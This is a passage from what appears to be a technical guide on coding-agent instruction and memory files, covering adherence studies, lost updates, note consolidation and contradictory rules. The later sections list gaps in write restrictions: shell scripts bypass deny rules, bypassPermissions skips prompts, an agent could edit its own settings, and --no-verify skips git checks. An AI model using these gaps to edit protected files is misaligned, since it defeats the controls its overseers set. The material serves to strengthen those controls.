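McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured adherence with a rule that no agent would follow by accident. A CLAUDE.md told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) A program then checked every function from 1,650 sessions. Without the file, the agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to between 60% and 68%, depending on how McMillan arranged the file:

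| What McMillan varied | Conditions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

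None of these differences was statistically significant. A further analysis found evidence that the effects of length and contradiction were close to zero, but the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points for position and number of files.

Anthropic advises keeping files below 200 lines because, it says, Claude follows longer files less reliably. McMillan's result for length is at odds with that advice but doesn't refute it, since McMillan tested one very simple rule and no file longer than 500 lines. The result does suggest that cutting a 300-line file to 150 lines won't, by itself, make Claude follow a simple rule more often.

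The coding task mattered much more than the file's layout. The agent tagged 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. One pair of tasks doesn't establish that agents are generally worse at following rules when they change existing code.

Adherence also fell as the agent wrote more code. The odds of following the rule, meaning the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it, dropped by about 5.6% with each further function:

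$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_1 \times 0.944^{\,n-1}$$

If the agent has a 70% chance of tagging its first function, the formula gives 57% for the eleventh. But the decline was uneven and varied between tasks. On the analytics page, the agent tagged 98% of the interface components among its first three functions and 14% of those it wrote near the end. Another task showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

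Two of McMillan's five tasks usually produced a single function, and the other three produced about 16. Although average compliance was about 64%, the published counts imply that at least 674 of the 690 longer sessions, or 98%, missed the comment at least once.

An agent saying it has understood a rule is weak evidence that it will follow the rule. Claude mentioned the comment rule in about one in ten sessions, and in those sessions it still omitted the comment from 28% of functions.

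Rates also vary between models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54.9% in the same arrangement where Sonnet 4.6 reached 67.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, counting only the functions it wrote, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code and sometimes asked a question instead of writing any code. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the percentages are probably out of date.

Agents seem to follow an instruction more often when it names a tool. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that difference could arise because projects that mention uv are the ones set up for it. However, agents also used uv and other project-specific tools more with the file than without it on the same tasks.

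### Whether the files help agents finish their tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on success and cost. They built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each task was a real bug or feature request, and the agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once without an instruction file, once with a file the agent had generated, and once with the developers' file.

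| | No file | Agent's file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average success | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

The developers' files raised average success by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The agents' files lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance. The 4-point difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, which is a reason for people rather than agents to write the instruction file if a project has one. Both kinds significantly increased cost. On 300 further tasks from well-known projects, the agents' files again made almost no difference to success and raised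 the cost by 20%.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no instructions, the whole AGENTS.md, or a folder of topic files that they could open when needed. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, with three runs of each task in each condition, or 288 runs in total.

| | No instructions | Whole AGENTS.md | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
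| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 30 of 51 | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

These results agree with Gloaguen and colleagues' but add little evidence, because repeating a task three times is much less informative than testing three tasks. Khatri calculates that the experiment would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take between 120 and 200 tasks. The paper's examination of why the agents failed is more useful.

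### Why following instructions rarely changes success

Many instructions concern things that tests don't check, such as commit messages, so an agent can follow them and still write code that doesn't work. McMillan's experiment showed no detectable relationship between adding the comment and passing the project's tests, after allowing for differences between tasks. Test results can also understate the value of a file. If Ruth wants a consistent commit format, an agent that follows it has helped her even if the success rate doesn't change.

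The agent can also find much of the information elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the projects' other documentation, including READMEs and example code. Agent-generated files then improved success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A file that summarises the README is therefore probably most useful when the project lacks a good one. Overviews of the code had little effect in the main experiment. Agents with a file took at least as many steps to reach the first relevant source file as those without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it several times, although the harness had already loaded it.

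Some tasks are hard for reasons that no general instruction addresses. Khatri looked at runs that had failed by only a few tests. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried only after an error. In another, it knew the relevant rule from the code but applied it incorrectly. Khatri reran two of these tasks on both agents, and the project's AGENTS.md never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

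Costs rise because agents follow the instructions in the files. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, agents given an instruction file ran more tests, searched more of the code and read more files. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the files that GPT-5.2 had generated, the cost per task fell from 47 to 37 cents, with no significant change in success. The extra testing may still be worth ten cents per task to a team that has to maintain the code.

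An instruction can also reduce work. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler that is one of Khatri's projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and the average run fell from 45 minutes to 34. The comparison rests on five tasks and could be chance, but one would expect such a warning to lead to fewer full test runs.

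### Why the studies disagree

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) appears to contradict the finding on cost. It tested Codex on tasks based on 124 past code changes from 10 repositories and, according to Khatri's summary, found that AGENTS.md files reduced the agent's running time and the number of tokens it wrote.

The difference in measurements may explain part of this. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the total price, which includes the cost of the text the model reads. An instruction file adds to that text at every step, so a run can cost more even if the agent writes less.

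The studies also used different files. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* selected repositories whose files seemed likely to give an agent practical help, and used only tasks that changed code. Gloaguen and colleagues included files that the agents had generated. A warning about slow tests will lower cost and an order to run every test will raise it, so there is no reason to expect all instruction files to have the same effect.

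Khatri offers another explanation for the disagreement. A file can't change the measured result of a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and the tasks in between differ from one agent to another. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for only one agent. Two studies with different agents could therefore detect a file's effect on different tasks. This is a good reason to try out tasks on each agent before an experiment, but it's a less convincing explanation of the existing disagreement, because Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment as a test of Claude models. It also included Codex and Qwen Code, and costs rose with all of them.

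### Contradictory rules

McMillan's contradictory rule was in AGENTS.md, which CLAUDE.md imported. It told the agent to put comments only above functions and never inside them. This conflicted with the rule to add a `// @tracked` comment, but the agent added that comment about as often as before.

The rule about `// @tracked` was precise, contained the word "MUST" and explained that an audit system required the comment. The opposing rule was general advice about keeping code readable, so an agent might well treat the precise rule as an exception. The result therefore doesn't establish that contradictions are harmless or that CLAUDE.md takes priority.

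An agent's choice is harder to predict when two conflicting commands are equally precise. If Ruth's AGENTS.md contains `npm install` and another loaded file contains `pnpm install`, McMillan's results don't indicate which one the agent will run, and Anthropic's documentation allows for either.

The simplest protection is to keep each rule in one place, as many projects already do. Of the 2,388 repositories in Zarzycki's sample with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, 1,540 use CLAUDE.md only to direct the agent to AGENTS.md, sometimes with a few additions. Another 598 maintain two files with separate contents, and these projects most need to compare them.

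### Files that have fallen behind the code

Developers add to instruction files more often than they delete from them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 edits and found that 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and 19 deleted some. The median edit to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every kind of file. As the files grow, people have more text to check each time the code changes, though the older lines may still be correct.

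No experiment described here measured the effect of outdated lines, but the findings on tools suggest that outdated commands are the most likely to cause trouble, because agents tend to run the commands they are given. In one edit from the sample, a developer changed `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup` in a project's installation instructions. An agent following the old line would have run pnpm's built-in `setup` command instead of the project's own script.

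An outdated command can also waste time without causing an error. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues describe a change to the logging program rsyslog in which the developers removed an instruction to run a style-checking script. Until then, an agent following the file would have kept running a check the project no longer wanted. Similarly, if the opshin developers made their test suite run in two minutes, the old warning could lead agents to test too little.

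A script can catch some of these problems by extracting the file paths and command names from AGENTS.md and reporting any that no longer exist. It can't detect that a command now does something different or that a warning is no longer true, so someone still has to read the file. The best time to check a line is when changing the code it describes, since the person making the change knows what is different.

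### Text compared with enforced settings

The model decides whether to follow instructions in a memory file, while a hook or permission setting lets the harness block an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates this with an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and its backups. Even with a warning in the prompt, the agent could still have deleted either.

The same book argues that a check has to control whether the agent can act. A review is only advice if the agent can still run a database change that the reviewer has marked as rejected.

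Enforced rules are much rarer than written ones. Baltes and colleagues found instruction files in 10,026 projects, agent settings files in 2,246 and hooks in 498. These counts leave out settings that developers keep on their own computers, as well as ordinary checks that apply to people and agents alike, which many projects had before they used agents. Some of the settings files also grant permissions instead of restricting them. Still, many projects probably rely on text alone for rules that a program could enforce.

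Daniel's rule against changing old database migrations is a good candidate. The team could run this command on every proposed change, before anyone merges it:

```
git diff --exit-code --diff-filter=MDR origin/main...HEAD -- migrations/
```

The command fails if the change modifies, deletes or renames a migration already on the main branch, but it allows new migrations. It catches these edits whether the agent forgot the rule, never loaded it or misunderstood it.

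Daniel has to make the rule more exact to automate it. His original line covers any migration that "has already run", while the command covers any migration already on the main branch. Those are usually the same files, but a developer may have run a new migration on a test database before merging it. The command also doesn't stop an agent from altering the live database directly, so the team should keep the database password out of the agent's reach.

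Some rules are hard to check automatically. For example, a program can flag code that reads the computer's local time, but it can't always tell whether the code will store that time or display it. McMillan recommends combining hooks that repeat an important rule during the session with automatic checks on the finished code. Even when a check exists, it still helps to include the rule in the instruction file, because an agent that knows the rule can avoid writing code that the check will reject.

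### What to expect from changing one line

The effect of an edit depends mostly on what the line asks for. Suppose Ruth makes four changes to the pool project's AGENTS.md:

| Change | Likely result in a new session |
|---|---|
| Replaces `npm install` with `pnpm install` | The agent will probably use pnpm, provided that no other loaded file still names npm |
| Adds "The full test suite takes 20 minutes; run only the relevant tests first" | Fewer full test runs and perhaps a shorter session |
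| Adds "Begin every function with a comment explaining its purpose" | Many functions will have the comment, but a long session will probably miss some |
| Adds a description of the project's folders | Little change, unless the project has almost no other documentation |

These edits probably won't make the agent solve noticeably more problems. The addition most likely to help is a fact the agent can't find in the code, such as the swimming pool's policy that members can book lanes eight days ahead and everyone else seven. Without that line, the agent would have to guess or ask. This is an inference from the experiments, since none of them tested such facts separately.

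Ruth can test an edit in a fresh session, as with the pnpm line in her notes. If a rule applies to every function, she needs to check the whole change, including the last functions the agent wrote. She should repeat the test when she switches models, because adherence to the same file varied quite a lot even among models from one company.

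## What happens when a person and an agent edit the same file

A running agent works from the copy of its memory files that the harness loaded earlier, so it may miss later changes. If a person corrects a file during a session, the agent can keep following the old text, or even save it over the correction. Checking the file for changes just before saving prevents most of these accidents. It doesn't help when a background process rebuilds the notes from older evidence, or when the person and the agent write contradictory lines in different places.

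### When a hand edit takes effect

According to Anthropic's user guide *Give Claude context*, Claude Code doesn't reread a project's CLAUDE.md on every turn. If someone adds a rule to the file during a session, that session picks it up when they run `/compact` or open the file through `/memory`. Otherwise the rule takes effect in their next session.

Claude Code also compacts long sessions automatically, so the new rule could reach the agent halfway through a task, at a moment Ruth didn't choose. Edits to the agent's own notes could reach it the same way, because Claude Code also reloads those from disk after compaction, according to the blog post *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025).

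Google's *Manage context and memory* warns that Gemini CLI won't immediately pick up an edit to GEMINI.md and tells users to type `/memory reload` to load it. They can then type `/memory show` to print all the loaded instructions and check that the new text is there.

| File | When a running session gets a hand edit |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder (Claude Code) | After compaction, or when the user opens the file through `/memory` |
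| MEMORY.md (Claude Code) | After compaction |
| GEMINI.md (Gemini CLI) | After `/memory reload` |
| AGENTS.md (Codex) | Not until the user restarts Codex |
| MEMORY.md (OpenClaw) | On the next turn |

In any of these products, Ruth can also ask the agent to reread the file. The agent then has the new text, but the old text stays in the context window until compaction, and models given both old and new versions of a fact sometimes use the old one. Telling the agent which line changed helps, but for an important correction, a new session is safer.

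Editing CLAUDE.md during a session makes the next request cost more. According to Anthropic's guide, a CLAUDE.md that Claude Code has sent within the last five minutes or so normally costs less to send again, but any change to the file cancels this discount for the next request. For a file of a few thousand tokens, the extra cost is too small to justify leaving a mistake uncorrected.

### How a correction disappears

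The agent's outdated copy does more harm when the agent writes to the file. Ruth once corrected the date of a lane closure in MEMORY.md from 21 to 12 January. Her correction could have disappeared like this:

1. At 10:00 the agent reads MEMORY.md, which contains the line "Two lanes close on 21 January".
2. At 10:04 Ruth opens the file, changes "21" to "12" and saves it.
3. At 10:09 the agent wants to add a note about refunds. It takes the text it read at 10:00, adds a line at the bottom and saves the whole file.
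4. The file now contains the note about refunds, and the closure is on 21 January again.

This is a lost update, a change that disappears because another writer saved a version based on older text. If *F* is the original file, *h* is Ruth's edit and *a* is the agent's, the file should contain both edits but contains only one:

$$\text{intended: } a(h(F)) \qquad\qquad \text{saved: } a(F)$$

Neither Ruth nor the agent sees an error message, because her editor saved the correction and the agent's write also succeeded. Unless she looks at the file again, an agent relying on that note will block two lanes on the wrong day.

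Ruth can also overwrite the agent's changes. If she has the file open in an editor while the agent adds a note, saving her older copy removes the note. Many text editors warn the user when a file has changed on disk, but not all do.

Database designers have dealt with lost updates for decades. Agents make them more likely because an agent may read a file early in a task and write to it much later. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, a comparison of coding agents with operating systems, describe the period of risk as lasting for the whole task. If Ruth edits the file at random moments, on average λ times an hour, the chance that at least one edit falls in a gap of *T* hours between the agent's read and its write is

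$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If a person edits the file at random times, about once an hour, the chance that an edit falls between the agent's read and its write is about 0.03% when that gap is one second and 28% when it is 20 minutes. In practice the edits won't be random, because people are most likely to open the notes when they have just watched the agent make a mistake, while it is still running.

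### Version checks and smaller edits

A version check would have stopped the agent at 10:09. When the agent reads a file, the harness records the file's state, such as its modification time or a fingerprint of its text. Before saving, the harness checks whether the file on disk still matches that record. If it doesn't, the harness rejects the write and prompts the agent to read the file again. The agent then finds "12 January", adds its note about refunds to the corrected text and saves the file.

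The instruction to reread matters because an agent that resends the same outdated text gets the same error, and each attempt uses tokens.

The timing of the check also matters. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a blog post about the program's code, describes two checks. Claude Code makes the first before it asks the user to approve a change, so that nobody spends time reviewing an edit that can't be applied. It makes the second after the user approves, immediately before writing. Without the second check, Ruth could correct the file in her editor while the approval window was open, then approve the agent's change and lose her correction.

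Claude Code writes the file immediately after the second check. Another program could still save the file between those two steps, since the post describes no lock to prevent it, but the time in which this can happen shrinks from minutes to a fraction of a second.

An agent can also reduce the risk by changing less text. Claude Code's Edit tool replaces one passage with another and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the old passage must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must appear only once unless Claude asks to replace every copy. If the file has changed since Claude last read it, the edit can still go ahead as long as the passage matches the current text. The result then includes a notice that the file contains other changes.

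In Ruth's case, the agent could safely reword the note about the local database, because that edit wouldn't touch her line. If it tried to replace "Two lanes close on 21 January", the tool wouldn't find that text, and the agent would have to reread the file.

Appending is safer still for new information, because the agent doesn't need to know what the file already contains. On Linux or macOS, it can append with a shell command:

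```
echo "- Refunds take five working days" >> MEMORY.md
```

The two arrows add the line to the end of the file as it exists at that moment. A single arrow would replace the entire file with that line.

| How the agent saves | If Ruth has changed a different line | If Ruth has changed the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the file without a version check | Her change is lost | Her change is lost |
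| Rewrites the file with a version check | The harness refuses the write | The harness refuses the write |
| Replaces one exact passage | Both changes survive | The tool finds no match and refuses |
| Appends a line | Both changes survive | Her change survives, but the new line may contradict it |

Appending can't correct or delete anything, so an append-only file will collect outdated lines. It may also outgrow what Claude Code loads, which is only the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md. Appending works best for daily logs and new observations. To make a correction, an agent should replace the exact passage, and it should rewrite the whole file only for occasional tidying.

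### What harnesses check and what models do

Li and colleagues tested whether three coding agents, Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, overwrite other people's edits. They changed a file after the agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. One experiment used the agent's notes, and the other used ordinary text and binary files.

They ran each experiment in two ways. In the scripted runs, a program took the model's place and issued a fixed series of tool calls, including a write based on the outdated text. These runs show whether the harness would stop such a write, whatever model had requested it:

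| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's own file-writing tool | Rejected the write | Overwrote the other edit | Overwrote the other edit |
| A shell command | Overwrote the other edit | Overwrote the other edit | Overwrote the other edit |

In the remaining runs, a real model chose its own actions. The other edit survived in all 99 valid runs, 30 with notes and 69 with other files. The model either read the file again before writing or appended its text. The researchers excluded another 12 runs because the write never finished.

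The results from the real model are reassuring for everyday use. If lost updates were common, 99 runs designed to provoke them should have produced some. But they can't rule out occasional losses. Li and colleagues calculate uncertainty with the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. When all *n* runs succeed, the lower end of its 95% range is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For 99 runs this gives 96%, so the results are compatible with a model that loses up to about 4% of such edits. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the calculation assumes the runs were independent, but many of them repeated the same situation.

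The scripted results matter because a model's behavior can change. Li and colleagues ran all three products with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude behaves in Claude Code or how Gemini behaves in Gemini CLI. A smaller model, or one near the end of a long session, might skip the second read. In that case, nothing in the Codex CLI or Gemini CLI harness would protect Ruth's correction, and Claude Code would protect it only if the agent used the file tool rather than the shell.

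Li and colleagues recommend a version check for every operation that reads a file, changes it and saves it. The check is easy to add to a file tool but much harder to add to the shell, which can run any program. A team can tell its agent to change memory files only with the file tool, but the model may not follow that instruction. Someone who corrects an important line while an agent is working should make sure the correction is still there when the session ends.

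The experiment with notes also showed that deleting a note left its text in the session transcript, where the harness had already recorded it. If Ruth's agent saved a customer's phone number in a note, she would have to delete both the note and the transcript to remove the number. Otherwise, a process that later reads the transcript for things worth remembering may find the number and save it again.

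### Notes that a background process rebuilds

Codex's background consolidation agent, which merges notes, could discard a correction hours after Ruth made it by hand. According to OpenAI's April 2026 description of the memory code, Codex stores each session's notes in a database and uses that database to update the files in `~/.codex/memories/` before the agent starts.

What happens to Ruth's hand edit therefore depends on which file she changes. The harness produces `raw_memories.md` and the session summaries from the database, so she will probably lose any correction she makes there at the next update. The harness leaves `MEMORY.md` and `memory_summary.md` for the consolidation agent to revise.

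Codex does at least detect an edit to MEMORY.md. The harness saves a copy of the folder after each successful consolidation and compares the current files with that copy before starting the next one. Ruth's edit alone would trigger a consolidation, and the agent would receive a list of changes that includes hers. After a successful run, the harness replaces its copy with the current files, so her edit won't appear on the next list.

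OpenAI's description doesn't explain how the agent would know that a person had made the change, and it gives no rule for keeping such changes. Suppose Codex has recorded that prices are in pounds, and Ruth changes the line in `MEMORY.md` to pence. The original record is still in the database, and Codex may copy it into `raw_memories.md` again. The consolidation agent would then see her correction alongside the older record that contradicts it.

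*Memory Writing Agent*, a copy of the consolidation agent's instructions from about April 2026, contains rules that could help or hurt Ruth. The agent should usually favor newer evidence if someone has validated it, and record the uncertainty when evidence conflicts and nothing resolves the conflict. But notes must also refer to the sessions that support them, and a line typed into a file has no supporting session. When Codex stops using an old session as a source, the agent has to delete notes that only that session supports. If Ruth has corrected one of those notes, the agent could delete her correction too. These instructions may have changed since.

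Codex may or may not therefore keep a correction made by hand in MEMORY.md, and nobody seems to have tested this. Correcting Codex in conversation is more reliable. If Ruth tells Codex in a new session that prices are in pence, it can extract a record that is more recent than the wrong one. A rule that must always apply still belongs in AGENTS.md.

A lock prevents two consolidations from running at once, but OpenAI mentions nothing to stop Ruth's text editor from saving a file while the agent is revising it. A lost update therefore seems possible here too.

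*读 Claude Code 源码* (2026), a Chinese-language blog post that quotes the program's code, describes a background agent that also writes to Claude Code's notes. It saves anything worth remembering when the main agent hasn't written a note itself. This agent starts with an exact copy of the conversation, including the notes as the session loaded them. If Ruth has corrected a line since they were loaded, both agents have the old version.

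### What repeated rewriting loses

A file can lose information even if nobody else is editing it. As in compaction, a model that makes its notes shorter or tidier may leave something out. Version checks don't detect this, because the agent has read the latest text every time. A note might change like this over three months:

```
November: Two lanes close on 12 January; keep lane 1 open for the school group
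December: Two lanes close on 12 January
January:  Check for lane closures before accepting bookings
```

Every version is true, but by January the agent no longer knows the date or that the school group needs a lane.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an extreme form of this problem, which it calls context collapse. In its example, an agent had built up about 18,000 tokens of notes and solved 66.7% of its tasks. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The paper proposes that agents add and revise small, separate entries instead of rewriting everything.

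That was one case with a 2025 model, and a simple limit on how much a rewrite may remove would have prevented it. OpenClaw has such a limit. Gradual losses are harder to catch because no version looks much worse than the one before.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured gradual losses in real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and film subtitles. They gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, so that a model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original. For example, a model would split a charity's ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them back into one file in date order.

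For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compared the content of the two documents rather than their exact wording. Listing a recipe's ingredients in a different order didn't lower the score, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered it a lot. Each document went through ten pairs of edits, or 20 edits in total, and the model made every edit in a new session. These are some of the average scores, where 100% would mean that nothing had changed:

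| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Most of the damage came from a few serious errors that a person could easily overlook, rather than many small ones.

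A short test was a poor guide to the long run. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, but by the end Kimi was ahead by 16 points. Nor did losses continue at a constant rate. If Claude Opus 4.6 had kept 94.2% of what remained after each pair of edits, its final score would have been

$$0.942^{10} \approx 0.55$$

or 55%, but it scored 73.1%. Perhaps a model tends to damage the most fragile parts of a document first, which leaves less to go wrong later.

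Python code was the only kind of document that most models, 17 of the 19, kept almost intact. They did worse with specialised formats and with ordinary prose, which makes up most of a notes file. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% or more after 20 edits in only 11 of the 52 fields.

When Laban and colleagues let four models read files, write files and run code, the models' final scores were 6 points lower on average than without tools. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models tended to write out files rather than run code to change them. The researchers describe their harness as basic, and the tools they list don't include one that replaces an exact passage, as Claude Code's Edit tool does.

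Models probably handle everyday notes better than these percentages suggest. Laban and colleagues chose edits that reorganised a whole document, which is much harder than adding one line to MEMORY.md, and AI companies have released newer models since. But a background process that merges notes, moves them between files and shortens them does the same kind of work as the models in the experiment. The documents, at 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, were also about as long as a full MEMORY.md. The experiment is a good reason not to have a model reorganise a notes folder every night just to keep it tidy.

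A system can keep these losses from building up by rebuilding its notes from the original records each time, instead of from the previous summary. Codex partly does this, since its database keeps the notes from each session. But rebuilding from those records can bring back a mistake that Ruth has removed. To avoid both problems, a harness would have to save her correction as a record too, dated later than the session it corrects.

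### Lines that contradict each other

Even if the file keeps every edit, it may not make sense. Suppose Ruth adds the pool's new booking policy near the top of MEMORY.md. That afternoon the agent reads some old code, draws its own conclusion and adds a line at the bottom:

```
- Members can book eight days ahead, everyone else seven
...
- Bookings open seven days ahead for all users
```

The agent had the latest version of the file, so a version check would pass. It didn't change Ruth's line, so nothing is lost. Even if they had worked on separate copies, git would merge the two changes without reporting a conflict. The next session loads both policies, and Claude may follow either one.

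In Claude Code 2.1.283 and later, a user can type `/doctor prompt-audit` to have Claude check the instruction files for conflicting rules and for references to files and commands that no longer exist. Claude reports what it finds, suggests edits, and changes nothing until the user agrees.

Anthropic lists CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md among the files this audit checks by default, but not MEMORY.md. If Ruth gives the audit the path of her notes folder, it checks that folder instead of the usual files. It could then find the two booking policies, since they are in the same file, but it might miss a note that contradicts a rule in AGENTS.md. She would have to compare those herself or ask Claude to read both.

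Claude can notice that the two lines conflict, but it can't tell from the file which policy the pool has adopted. Ruth knows, so she can delete the agent's line. She should also update the old code, or the agent may read it again and write the same note.

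## Separate files, version history and merging

A person and an agent can avoid erasing each other's work by writing in separate files and keeping those files under git. Unless someone sets up stricter controls, this separation lasts only if the agent keeps to its own files. Git can restore any committed version, but it doesn't check the meaning of the text it merges, so a successful merge can still leave the agent with two contradictory statements.

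### Who may write where

Claude Code already divides authorship, with people writing CLAUDE.md and Claude writing the notes. This is only a convention, because Claude can edit CLAUDE.md with the same tools it uses on any other project file. Anthropic's `/init` command, which drafts a CLAUDE.md for a project, does suggest changes to an existing file instead of overwriting it, though. Separate files still prevent many accidents, because two writers who never save the same file can't overwrite each other's changes.

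If Daniel, Ruth and the agent all edit one file, Daniel can mark the lines he wants the agent to leave alone:

```
<!-- Agents: do not change the next two lines -->
- Store all times in UTC; convert them only for display
- Never change a file in `migrations/` that has already run
```

Claude Code strips comments when it loads a CLAUDE.md, so Claude sees this warning only if it opens the file itself. It would normally do that before editing, but a shell command can change a line Claude has never read. An ordinary sentence is safer because it loads in every session, though Claude may still disregard it. In McMillan's experiment, Claude missed even a precise rule about a third of the time, but leaving a line alone is probably easier than remembering to add one.

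Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem*, a set of instructions for its coding agent from early 2026, describes a stricter marker. A file can begin with the setting `read_only: true`, which only the user or Letta's server may add or remove. Before each commit, git runs a script that rejects any change the agent has made to such a file. Anyone can skip the script with git's `--no-verify` option, but according to Letta, its server would refuse the same changes anyway. If an agent keeps its memory only on the user's computer, there is no server to refuse them. Letta has since changed some of these rules.

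In Claude Code, Ruth can block edits to a whole file through the settings:

```
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["Edit(./AGENTS.md)"] },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": { "denyWrite": ["./AGENTS.md"] }
  }
}
```

Ruth needs both the `deny` rule and the sandbox. According to August 2026 guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code checks the `deny` rule before it uses one of its own file tools, but the rule doesn't stop a Python script that the agent starts from the shell. The sandbox stops the script's write because the operating system blocks it whatever program attempts it. The sandbox is off by default, according to lecture slides from UT Austin, so a user who sets only the `deny` rule leaves the file writable from the shell. The sandbox also applies to git, so the agent can't run `git pull` to fetch Daniel's latest AGENTS.md, and Ruth has to do that herself.

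An agent that could rewrite the settings could remove the block. Claude Code normally asks the user before writing to the `.claude` folder, which holds a project's settings, but Anthropic warns that the `bypassPermissions` mode skips this prompt. A company can put the `deny` rule in centrally managed settings, which users can't override.

### Holding changes for review

A harness can also let the agent propose a change and let a person decide whether to accept it, as Gemini CLI does with its review inbox. *agent-memory* (2026), an open-source tool that keeps a project's memory in Markdown, sorts proposals by how long they are likely to matter. In version 0.5.1, the agent's working notes and warnings take effect immediately. Conventions, design decisions and descriptions of the code wait until someone sees the diff and applies it. The tool runs a version check before applying a change.

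This review covers only changes made through the tool, and the agent can still edit the Markdown files directly. The tool's command-line version also has an option that applies a proposal immediately, on the assumption that whoever ran the command has reviewed it. An agent with shell access could run it too. The project's published tests measure retrieval, and a search put a relevant section among the top five results for 98% of 28 queries. The tests don't measure whether reviewed memory is more accurate.

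*memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for approval requests, so that one review screen could work with several kinds of store. By default, these requests cover saving, forgetting and merging memories but not their expiry, so an old memory could disappear without anyone approving it.

| Boundary | Who or what enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate files | The model, by choice | The agent can edit either file |
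| "Do not edit" text | The model, by choice | The agent can ignore or miss it |
| Letta's `read_only` setting | A git script and, it seems, Letta's server | Uncommitted changes on the user's disk |
| Claude Code's `deny` rule | The harness | Programs started from the shell |
| Claude Code's sandbox | The operating system | Claude Code's own file tools |
| Review in *agent-memory* | The memory tool | Direct edits to the Markdown |

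### What the history shows

A diff shows Ruth what has changed, `git blame` names the author of each line's latest change, and `git revert` undoes an earlier commit while keeping later ones. For the pool project's AGENTS.md, `git blame` might print this, in shortened form:

```
4f1c09ab (Ruth   2026-09-07) - Run `npm test` before every commit
b82e7d30 (Daniel 2026-09-21) - Store all times in UTC; convert them only for display
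e05a91cc (Ruth   2026-10-02) - Never change a file in `migrations/` that has already run
```

Git credits the last line to Ruth, but the agent wrote it. Git takes the author's name from the settings on Ruth's computer, and the agent commits with those settings unless someone tells it otherwise. This does no harm here, because Ruth asked for the rule. But if the agent had inferred the rule from old code, Daniel would still see Ruth's name beside it and might trust it more than he should.

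The agent can give itself as the author:

```
git commit --author="Coding agent <agent@example.com>" -m "Add migration rule at Ruth's request"
```

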